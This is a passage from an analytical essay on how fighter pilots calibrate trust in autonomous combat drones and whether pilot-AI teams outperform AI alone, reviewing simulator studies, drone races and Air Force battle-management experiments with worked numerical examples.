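The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has worked with CCAs warns that an AI's action can be both unexpected and correct. Suppose that when checking, a pilot wrongly overrides one correct action in ten, with a loss of 40 each time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the average loss is 3.8 per check, nearly as much as the 4 that the check prevents. But the pilot also learns something about r by checking, and a pilot who never checks may not notice when the AI gets worse.

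### Reading trust from eyes and workload

To correct a pilot's trust during a flight, one must first measure it. Asking pilots about their trust takes their attention, so researchers have looked for signs of it that they can record without asking. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this in real aircraft. Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine short live-flight scenarios, in which they managed a wider mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight.

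The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the mission task. They identified three possible signs of trust: whether pilots disengaged the AI, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working. Conventional questionnaires supported these.

Highland and colleagues could not yet sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Two pilots may glance at the AI equally rarely, one because it is flying well within its abilities and the other out of complacency, and an eye tracker would record the same thing for both. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs the AI's skill (P_auto) and the pilot's (P_man) at that moment, and no sensor on the pilot can measure P_auto. The same difficulty applies to the higher trust that Smith and Schnell reported with their attention aid.

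Gaze is also hard to interpret. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) expected people who trusted a system to look longer at the important parts of its screen, and people who distrusted it to look around for reassurance. But when an AI is flying, a pilot who looks for a long time at what it is doing could just as easily be suspicious of it.

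Their participants directed four or eight simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. The software suggested flight paths, and its suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 about every 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers divided each person's ratings into low and high at that person's median, and set out to train a program to tell the two apart from gaze alone.

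Splitting each person's ratings at their own median removes differences in how people use the scale, but also removes the absolute level of trust, which is needed for calibration. A 3 counts as high trust from someone who usually answers 2, while a 4 counts as low trust from someone who usually answers 5. Even a perfect program trained on these labels could detect that a pilot trusts the AI more than usual, but not that the pilot trusts it too much.

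Gibbs and colleagues also dropped six of their 31 recruits because their trust ratings varied too little to train the program. But people who report the same trust whether the advice is good or bad may be the ones whose trust most needs correcting.

### Good advice, bad advice and first impressions

Scielzo and Lin (2025) came closer to measuring calibration in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, because they controlled the machine's accuracy. Their employer, the military training company CAE USA, paid for the study. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had almost no flying experience.

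Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet, on missions to destroy enemy air defences. Every mission had five radar tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score against each drone's own data. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

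Participants rated their trust on the tablet from 1 to 5, and the rating panel blinked if they went 45 seconds without an entry. Trust averaged 3.82 on missions with good or initially good advice and 2.37 on missions with bad or initially bad advice. This large difference suggests that people can adjust their trust within a mission of at most 15 minutes if somebody tells them promptly how the machine did. But pilots in a war will often not learn for hours whether a target was real, and they may never find out.

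Two of the four missions mixed good and bad advice. According to the paper's account of the results, one began with three bad recommendations and ended with two good ones, and the other did the reverse. Trust on the mixed missions didn't differ significantly from trust on the consistent missions that started the same way. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start anchors trust, and that later changes in accuracy do little to move it.

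A pilot who stays suspicious after a bad first ten minutes would be a real problem, but the study's design can't isolate the effect of first impressions. The first three recommendations made up most of each mission, so even if a participant's trust perfectly tracked the quality of the advice, their average trust would still have been closer to its level in the opening. The paper's table and text also give different schedules for two of the missions. A better test would measure trust after each recommendation and include missions where the early advice is in the minority.

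Trust was also a poor guide to performance. Trust ratings made during missions had no significant relationship with how accurately participants identified tracks. Ratings from a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy, but by then participants had seen how well they had done, so success may have raised their trust rather than trust improving their performance.

The heart-rate results are weaker still. Much of the data from participants' wrist sensors was lost because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes. The remaining data covered only the pilots. Their heart rates changed more in the 30 seconds either side of a message about their last decision than at other times. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations. Even a larger difference might only have reflected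 pleasure or annoyance at the message, rather than trust. In a real jet, hard turns also change heart rate, which would probably mask such a small effect.

### When one drone in four makes a mistake

A pilot directing several drones needs a separate level of trust for each. Laboratory research gave some reason to doubt that people do this. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, cites a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. Researchers call this contagion, or the pull-down effect.

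Mator, Joseph Lyons (who also led the surveys of Auto GCAS pilots) and their colleagues tested whether it happens to fighter pilots. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. Each scenario had four CCAs, and in four of the scenarios one of these drones misbehaved.

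Mator and Piper describe the error as a drone lagging behind in formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end, the pilots chose one drone to strike an important ground target, so the researchers could compare what pilots said about trust with what they did. In some scenarios all four drones had the same name, "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others two drones had each name.

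Contrary to expectation, one drone's error did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, and giving the drones different names made no clear difference. The unreliable drone required more mental effort than the others. Pilots who trusted a drone more also reported less workload, which could mean either that trust reduces workload or that pilots trust a drone more when it is easier to manage.

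Lyons told Dolan that this was one study with "a pretty small sample size" and needed repeating. With thirteen pilots, the study could have missed a moderate pull-down effect. The error was also mild and easy to attribute to one aircraft. A more serious error, such as a drone firing at a friendly jet, might well change how pilots felt about the whole formation.

Pilots may also not always be right to keep trusting the other drones. If one drone lags because of a damaged engine, the other three are probably fine. But if it lags because its software misjudges distances, and all four run the same software, the error is a good reason to trust the others less. War on the Rocks reports that the Air Force's CCA variants share a core of autonomy software. Pilots would therefore need to know whether a fault lies in the aircraft or the software, which they can't tell just from seeing a drone fall behind.

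### Showing the pilot how confident the machine is

The AI may help pilots calibrate their trust by displaying how likely it is to succeed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display of a decision aid's confidence in its own ability to do its task. The display updated continually and showed how that confidence had changed over time. According to Taylor's summary, people calibrated their trust better with this display than when they knew only the system's overall reliability.

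The checking rule shows why this could help a lot. Take an AI that is right 95 percent of the time overall, but 99 percent of the time in nine situations out of ten and only 59 percent in the tenth. With the earlier values for a slow task, a pilot who knows only the average should check every action, which prevents a loss of 4 per action at a cost of 2. A pilot who can see which situation the AI is in should check only in the tenth, which prevents a loss of about 3.3 per action at a cost of 0.2. The net benefit rises from 2 to about 3.1 per action, with a tenth as many checks.

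Taylor's dogfight display used the same idea. It showed the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds as a short code on the visor, such as "W30: 75" for 75 percent. A separate program, not the AI itself, was to estimate this chance from how the AI had done in similar situations. After the pilots had tried the display, Taylor thought the figure would probably have to combine the AI's own assessment with an outside one.

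To test such a figure, engineers can collect every moment when the display read 75 and count the wins that followed. If there were 200 such moments, the AI should have won about 150 of them. A display that always showed the AI's average win rate would pass this test without helping the pilot judge the current fight, so the figure also has to rise before wins and fall before losses. The estimate is likely to be worst in a new kind of fight, when the pilot most needs it, because there may be no similar situations to draw on.

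A confidence score that is wrongly high can do more harm than no score. Scielzo and Lin's participants saw a confidence score throughout, and it misled them on the bad missions. Taylor adds that a display can damage trust even when the AI flies well, and that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lead pilots to trust the AI less. Manufacturers may be reluctant to build such a display.

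Okamura and Yamada tried a simpler approach, also described by Taylor. Their software gave a cue only when a person's behaviour suggested miscalibrated trust. All four kinds of cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue. This approach would suit a crowded visor, but the software has to detect the miscalibration first, and flight researchers haven't yet managed that.

### Automation bias

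Automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues blamed for some of the Patriot operators' errors, is a form of overtrust. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

The bias is hard to prove after an accident. By the checking rule, a busy pilot should often leave a 99 percent reliable AI unchecked, and will then accept a wrong output about one time in a hundred. An investigator who sees only that one case may call it bias, even though the pilot's policy was sound. The charge is fairer when checking was clearly worthwhile, or when contrary evidence was already in plain view and took no effort to notice.

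Scielzo and Lin's results suggest automation bias but don't establish it. Participants identified fewer tracks correctly when the advice was bad, although they could open the drones' own data and check it. But they also followed the advice less often on those missions, so they were not accepting it blindly. Nobody did the task without advice, so we can't tell whether bad advice made people perform worse than they would have alone, as automation bias would predict.

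On one of the four missions, participants who reported a higher workload followed the recommendations less (a correlation of −0.51) and identified fewer tracks correctly. Perhaps rejecting advice created the extra work. The other missions showed no such relationship, so this is weak evidence on whether a higher workload makes people follow the advice more or less.

Some researchers try to predict who will be biased by asking about general beliefs about automation. The questionnaire in Lyons's study includes the statement "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." A pilot who agrees might trust an AI completely until its first mistake and then refuse to use it. Scielzo and Lin gave their participants three questionnaires about attitudes to automation, and only two of them correlated significantly with each other. Pilots scored higher than the other participants on one measure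 of readiness to trust technology, but they were also 17 years older on average. Air forces shouldn't yet use such scores to choose who flies with an AI.

### What a clean record can prove

Even a perfectly rational pilot needs evidence of the AI's reliability, and a short run of successes supplies surprisingly little. Suppose an AI fails on a fraction p of flights, independently each time. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance equal 5 percent:

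| Flights without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 20 perfect flights, an AI could still fail about one time in seven. A pilot who has flown with it for a month without trouble may feel sure of it, even though an AI too unreliable for anyone to fly with could have the same record. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean flights, just as it took that many correct decisions in the earlier example of choosing targets. If one flight goes wrong, the total rises to about 4,700.

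One test aircraft making ten flights a week would need nearly six years to complete 3,000 flights. A fleet of 150 drones, each flying twice a week, would complete them in ten weeks. So pilots can't base high trust on their own experience and have to rely on other people's, as most F-16 pilots did with Auto GCAS. That works only if squadrons report failures honestly and the drones all run the same software. If an update changes how the AI flies, at least part of the count has to start again. The X-62A's software changed so many times between test flights that the flights were closer to a series of short tests of different programs than to one long test of a single program.

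Simulation can shorten the wait. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports Frank Kendall's view that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises. But simulated flights may be more useful for finding failures than for adding to the 3,000, because engineers still have to use real flights to check how realistic the simulator is.

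### Whether calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied trust calibration too broadly. Benk and Sokol accept it for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as success. In large-world problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, and there may be no correct answer to calibrate trust against.

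Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was accurate and the hiker's trust was justified, but the hiker may have needed to ask about shelter, or whether to go on at all. Measuring trust in the recommendation wouldn't have revealed that need.

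In air combat, avoiding the ground is a small-world problem, while choosing between chasing a retreating bomber and protecting a tanker is a large-world one. An AI could be right 99 percent of the time about which choice shoots down more aircraft, but that may be the wrong basis for choosing. The checking rule has the same limit, since someone has to define an error and put a number on the loss.

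Benk and Sokol also point out that delegating to a trusted adviser is only one way to handle uncertainty. People also adopt rules, follow routines and move in small steps, and pilots do all three. A pilot who locks the weapons doesn't have to decide how far to trust the AI with them, and a squadron that gives an AI one new task at a time can learn from each before adding the next.

The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and it concedes that judging a decision by its process is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Calibration is also still needed in a fight, because once the AI starts a hard turn, the pilot can only let it continue or stop it, and needs a fair idea of how often such turns are mistakes. The paper's criticism applies more to choices made before the fight, when a pilot has time to question the goal as well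 as the advice.

### What the US Air Force is changing

Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. According to a test pilot writing in War on the Rocks, Air Force headquarters is revising its flying publications to cover autonomous aircraft, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs. The pilot reviewed the drafts and found that no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

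The article describes the first live flight of the shared autonomy software in one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and speed and choose its own turns to stay inside a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the test pilot ordered it onto a planned heading to avoid a possible collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout, but pilots won't have one in combat.

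The writer wants a single manual for commanding agents of every type. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, express the risk as a probability, and take into account how much attention the operator can spare. The checking rule uses nearly the same terms. The proposal is sensible, but estimating the probability of rare failures would take thousands of flights or very good simulators. Its advice to judge surprises on their merits also works only if the operator has time to judge. When a collision is possible within seconds, stopping the agent first, as the test pilot did, is probably the better habit.

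Pilot training is developing more slowly than the aircraft. In a June 2026 workforce plan, the Air Force promised baseline AI literacy for all personnel, according to Collins (2026), in *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force*, but a pilot can't learn from general knowledge of AI how often a particular drone misjudges a turn. Practice with the drones should help more. The Experimental Operations Unit, which is giving operators CCAs to work with, took part in the October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot directed one, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reports that CCAs will also join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

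Exercises build familiarity, which can raise trust whether or not the drone is reliable. Instructors could guard against this by putting faults into simulated drones and scoring pilots on which manoeuvres they stop. If a pilot sees twenty surprising manoeuvres, ten of them faults and ten of them good tactics, stopping all twenty gives ten correct answers, and so does stopping none. Only a pilot who can tell the faults from the tactics will score higher.

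## Does a pilot with an AI do better than the AI alone?

A pilot who can tell an AI's faults from its tactics could also improve on an AI that already flies well. It is hard to say whether pilots do this, partly because the claim that human-machine teams perform better can mean two things. It can mean that a pilot with an AI beats the same pilot without one, or that the team beats whichever of the two does better alone, which is much harder to achieve.

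Suppose a pilot wins 60 percent of fights alone, an AI wins 90 percent alone, and the two together win 80 percent. The AI has helped the pilot, but an air force that only wanted to win would use the AI alone. Anyone who wants to keep the pilot to improve performance therefore has to show that the team also beats the AI alone.

### When overriding the AI pays

The simplest way for a pilot to help is to override the AI when it is wrong. Let r be the AI's success rate, d the share of its errors that the pilot rescues, and w the share of its correct actions that the pilot wrongly overrides. If every wrong override turns a success into a failure, overriding raises the success rate only when

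(1 − r) × d > r × w

The left side is the share of all actions that the pilot rescues, and the right side is the share that the pilot spoils. Suppose the AI succeeds 95 percent of the time and the pilot rescues half of its errors. In 1,000 actions, the AI makes 50 errors and the pilot rescues 25 of them. The team does better than the AI alone only if the pilot spoils fewer than 25 of the other 950 actions, so w must be below about 2.6 percent.

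| AI's success rate (r) | Errors the pilot rescues (d) | Wrong overrides must stay below (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 21% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% |

The better the AI, the fewer wrong overrides a pilot can make before the two together do worse than the AI alone. If the AI's success rate rises from 95 to 99 percent and the pilot still rescues half its errors, this limit falls to a fifth of what it was. Speed also lowers the limit, because it lowers d. The 16 percent in the third row comes from the earlier illustration of two closing fighters, where it was the share of errors caught by a pilot who only glanced at the AI.

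The condition counts all failures equally, which often isn't realistic. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the pilot in the second row can wrongly override up to 26 percent of the AI's correct actions. A safety pilot on a test flight is in roughly this position, because a needless stop wastes a few minutes while a missed error could destroy the aircraft. In a real dogfight, breaking off a correct defensive turn could also destroy the aircraft, so the stricter limit from counting failures equally is more realistic.

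### What experiments outside the cockpit have found

Most of the evidence on whether human-AI teams do better than their better member alone comes from work other than flying. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people and an AI did separately and together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

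| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The last two rows matter most for aviation because they suggest that a team's value depends on whether the person or the AI is better to begin with.

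Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent. To reach that score, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. With the hotel reviews, they changed four more right answers to wrong ones, per 100 reviews, than wrong answers to right ones.

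The researchers think this is because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that holds for pilots, they will be least useful as supervisors on the tasks where the AI beats them most clearly.

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is much closer to the advisory view, or to a pilot with a veto, than to delegation. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope they will make pilots better supervisors.

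The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages predict little about any particular cockpit. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Unlike a hotel review, an opponent's aircraft can change what it's doing while the pilot is assessing it.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) studied a faster task that required continuous control. It compared all-human teams with teams that believed one member was an AI. The all-human teams did better, and the gap widened as the task got harder. A human expert was secretly controlling the "AI", so a lack of skill probably wasn't the main problem. The researchers point to the AI member's limited ability to adapt to how its teammates communicated and behaved under stress. A fighter pilot might perform worse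 for the same reason, even with an AI that flies well. The experiment didn't test an AI alone, so it can't show whether one would have done better without human teammates.

### What contests show about the machine's skill

Contests between people and machines are relevant evidence if the value of a team depends on who is better alone. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an Air Force pilot 5-0, having also outperformed programs from seven other companies, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). The pilot flew in virtual reality. A simulator can give software the opponent's exact position, while a real aircraft has to estimate it from sensors that may be wrong or detect nothing.

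Races between drones, which people normally steer through gates by video, have tested AI against human pilots in real flight. An autonomous drone called Swift beat champion pilots in head-to-head races in 2022, and its developers published the results in 2023. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculate from the recordings in *On Your Own* that Swift's best lap was only slightly faster than the best human's, at 5.11 seconds against 5.19. Swift used only its own sensors during the races, but its developers had used an external motion-tracking system on the track to train the software that corrected its errors.

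Bosello and colleagues then raced a drone on a track that had never had such a system. This time the human won, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60. Their comparison of earlier work also includes flights in which a drone could use external tracking throughout. That drone completed a lap in 3.20 seconds, while the human needed 6.04.

These results suggest that a machine benefits a lot from accurate position information. But the tracks and drones differed, and the pilot in the flights with external tracking reached less than half the top speed of the pilot who beat the drone. Part of the gap in results may therefore come from differences between the pilots.

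### The Abu Dhabi drone race

Better software can also change who wins within a few months. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi, without external tracking at any stage. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports that this was the first time an autonomous drone had won an independently organised race against people.

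The track ran through 11 square gates, with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. Drones had to complete two laps. At one point they flew through an upper gate and immediately dived back through another directly below it. The Delft drone carried a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors. One neural network found the gates in each image, and other software used their corners to estimate the drone's position. A second, very small network turned that estimate directly into commands for the four motors, 500 times a second.

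The drone's best time was 16.56 seconds by its own measurement, and it reached about 100 kilometres an hour. It met three human world champions in turn:

| Round | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 seconds | No finishing time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 seconds | No finishing time |
| Final | No finishing time | No finishing time |

None of the three champions has a finishing time against the drone, so the tournament provides no comparison of completed runs. The drone has no finishing time in the final either, and presumably won by getting further than its opponent.

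Still, the human crashes don't explain the result on their own, because the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, nearly two seconds slower than the drone's quarter-final time. The champions may also have crashed because they were trying to keep up. Two of them had finished in 23 and 24 seconds in earlier heats against other AI drones that failed to finish, which suggests that they flew more cautiously when a slower time was enough to win.

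The drone was less impressive on reliability. The team trained several versions of the control network, each named after its fastest time in whole seconds. M17, which won the separate time trial for AI teams and flew the quarter-final, finished five of its seven flights. M23 was much slower but completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. M17 crashed twice, both times because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its range. After the engineers replaced those readings with predictions, M17 finished all three of its remaining flights, but that is far too few to show that the problem was solved.

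The AI failed in two flights out of seven, but a supervisor who saw the drone heading for the edge of a gate would usually have been too late to save it. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza measured a delay of 220 milliseconds between gaze and thrust in expert drone racers, and at top speed the drone travelled about six metres in that time.

People helped between flights instead, which made this a successful human-machine team of a sort. They chose how much reliability to give up for speed, using M17 in the quarter-final and then switching to the faster M16. After a crash or repair, they flew a slower version around the track and used the recording to correct the camera's alignment.

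The race also left out most of what makes air combat difficult. The drone carried a map of the gates, and its vision software relied on their rectangular shape. It couldn't detect other drones. That didn't hurt it in the knockout races, but in a race between four AI drones it caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and came third. A fighter pilot can't know in advance where an opponent will be, and the opponent will try to be hard to predict.

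People also adapt to new courses without retraining. Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (*Autonomous Drone Racing*, 2023) note that expert pilots can learn a new track within minutes, although their skills take years to acquire. They attribute the early superhuman results to controlled conditions and list safety and adapting to new tasks as the main unsolved problems. The Abu Dhabi race weakens the objection about controlled conditions, because the organisers controlled the drone and the hall, but doesn't remove it.

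### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

Pilots who delegate the flying to an AI would still make the larger decisions, so it also matters whether people make those decisions better than an AI does. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments come closest to testing this, though the participants were battle managers rather than pilots.

The first experiment tested software that helped staff work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable. Aerospace America reports that the software cut the average decision time to one-seventh. In the second, the software matched weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says it was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent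 to more than 90 percent.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the experiments, gave a more cautious account. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans were workable. He described the kind of mistake it made, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

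Finding such mistakes can take up much of the time saved. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the operators needed to write three of their own. Checking only the three most promising would take six minutes, but the officer would then depend on the software to rank the plans correctly.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most striking comparison. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain, and software from several teams, had to plan responses to problems such as an attack by a bomber or the loss of an airbase. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

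| | Time to produce plans | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison sets the best of several tools, at 97 percent, against typical human performance, at 48 percent. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force's simulation also didn't include weather, and organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

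Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the scenarios also involved electronic warfare and a drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

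Both sides received a briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each weapon worked. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but the software didn't. The developers of the best tool had also put the briefing's data into a consistent format and translated its text into a form the software could use. So the 97 percent partly reflects work that people had time to do in advance, whereas in a war, information would keep arriving in whatever form the sender chose.

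The result is still useful, because stress, unfamiliar problems and too much to read are common in real operations, and a machine that copes with them has an advantage. But the experiment shows only that software can beat people on problems outside their normal training, and at one of the 13 planning steps that Ohlund's team counts.

The Air Force's account also gives no success rate for the plans that staff and software made together. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her improvements may have made those plans better than either she or the AI could have produced alone. If the best tool really is right 97 percent of the time, staff who correct half of its wrong plans would improve on it only if they spoiled less than about 1.5 percent of its good ones.

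Articles on two later experiments give no new figures for the quality of the plans. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions and better teaming. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers at another DASH event collected data on workload.

### Sharing the controls

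Unlike planners, who can take turns with the software, a pilot and an AI may have to control one aircraft at the same moment. Several studies of small drones show that sharing control can help the pilot greatly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people attempted 560 landings, half of them with an AI assistant. They succeeded in 51 percent of attempts alone and 98 percent with the assistant. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023) made the task harder by also requiring participants to line the drone up with the platform. The success rate fell to 17 percent without the assistant but was still about 96 percent with it.

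These gains are large, but they only show that pilots do better with the assistant than without it. The assistant had to infer from the pilot's movements where to land. If someone had told it the landing spot, it might have done as well or better by itself.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) came closest to testing whether a pilot with an AI does better than the AI alone. They tested the pilot alone, the AI copilot alone and the two together, with 12 people playing a computer game called Lunar Lander and four flying a real drone. Their software estimates how well each possible action would turn out, discards those below a threshold, and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to what the pilot asked for.

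Suppose the software scores five thruster settings at 100, 95, 90, 40 and 10, with a threshold of 80. If the pilot asks for the setting scored 90, the software uses it, even though two others scored higher. If the pilot asks for the setting scored 10, the software uses whichever of the top three is closest to the one requested. Always choosing the best setting would be a mistake, because people steer by watching what their own movements do, and a pilot whose commands have no effect will soon give worse ones.

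The team succeeded more often than either the pilot or the copilot alone, although it crashed more often than the copilot. The copilot wasn't given the pilot's intended landing site, so it could hardly have succeeded often on its own. The result shows that a person who knows the goal can help a machine that hasn't been given it. An AI fighter would usually have its orders before take-off, and the pilot would add less if those orders were complete. Few people took part, particularly in the tests with the real drone.

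Engineers have tested a similar division of control in a fighter, with software restraining the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of the X-62A in September 2024 in which software altered a human pilot's commands when they would have broken a safety limit. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This arrangement could prevent some of the pilot's mistakes while keeping the pilot's judgement, but the flights tested whether the limits held, so they don't show whether the pilot and the software together would fight better than an AI alone.

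### The missing comparison

No published flight or simulator study of air combat appears to have compared a pilot alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same missions. The main performance argument for keeping the pilot, that a pilot with an AI does better than the AI alone, is therefore unproved. The opposite claim is also unproved, because an AI that beats a pilot in a duel might do even better with that pilot's help.

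The best argument that a pilot with an AI would do better than the AI alone is that they can divide the work, not that the pilot can override the AI. Suppose a mission succeeds only if someone chooses the right goal and someone flies well enough to achieve it. Say, with invented figures, that the pilot chooses correctly 90 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent, while the pilot flies well enough 80 percent of the time and the AI 95 percent. If the two parts are independent, the pilot alone succeeds in 72 percent of missions, the AI alone in 66.5 percent, and the two together, with the pilot choosing and the AI flying, in 85.5 percent.

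The advantage disappears if the AI also becomes better at choosing goals. If it chose correctly 92 percent of the time, it would succeed in 87.4 percent of missions alone, and working with the pilot would lower that rate. The contests give good reason to think machines can outfly people in some conditions. Nobody has shown in a comparable way that pilots choose goals better than an AI, and DASH gives some reason to doubt it, at least for problems that people haven't trained for.

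Researchers could test this in a simulator. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, have already connected AI fighters to a widely used military simulation in which people can fly with and against them. A fair test would give the AI flying alone the same orders as the pilot, so that the team didn't win merely because only the pilot knew the goal. It would also include missions in which the right choice is to hold fire or go home, since a contest scored only by aircraft shot down favours whoever flies best.

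In a simulator, unlike in flight, researchers can also return to the moment the pilot overrode the AI and let the AI continue, to see whether it would have succeeded. Repeating this many times would give estimates of d and w, the two unknowns in the override condition.

The test would need about 1,500 missions in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 97 percent success rate from a 95 percent one. Two of the three conditions involve a pilot, so people would have to fly about 3,000 missions. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours, or ten hours apiece for 25 pilots. The actual total would be somewhat higher because missions flown by the same pilot aren't independent.
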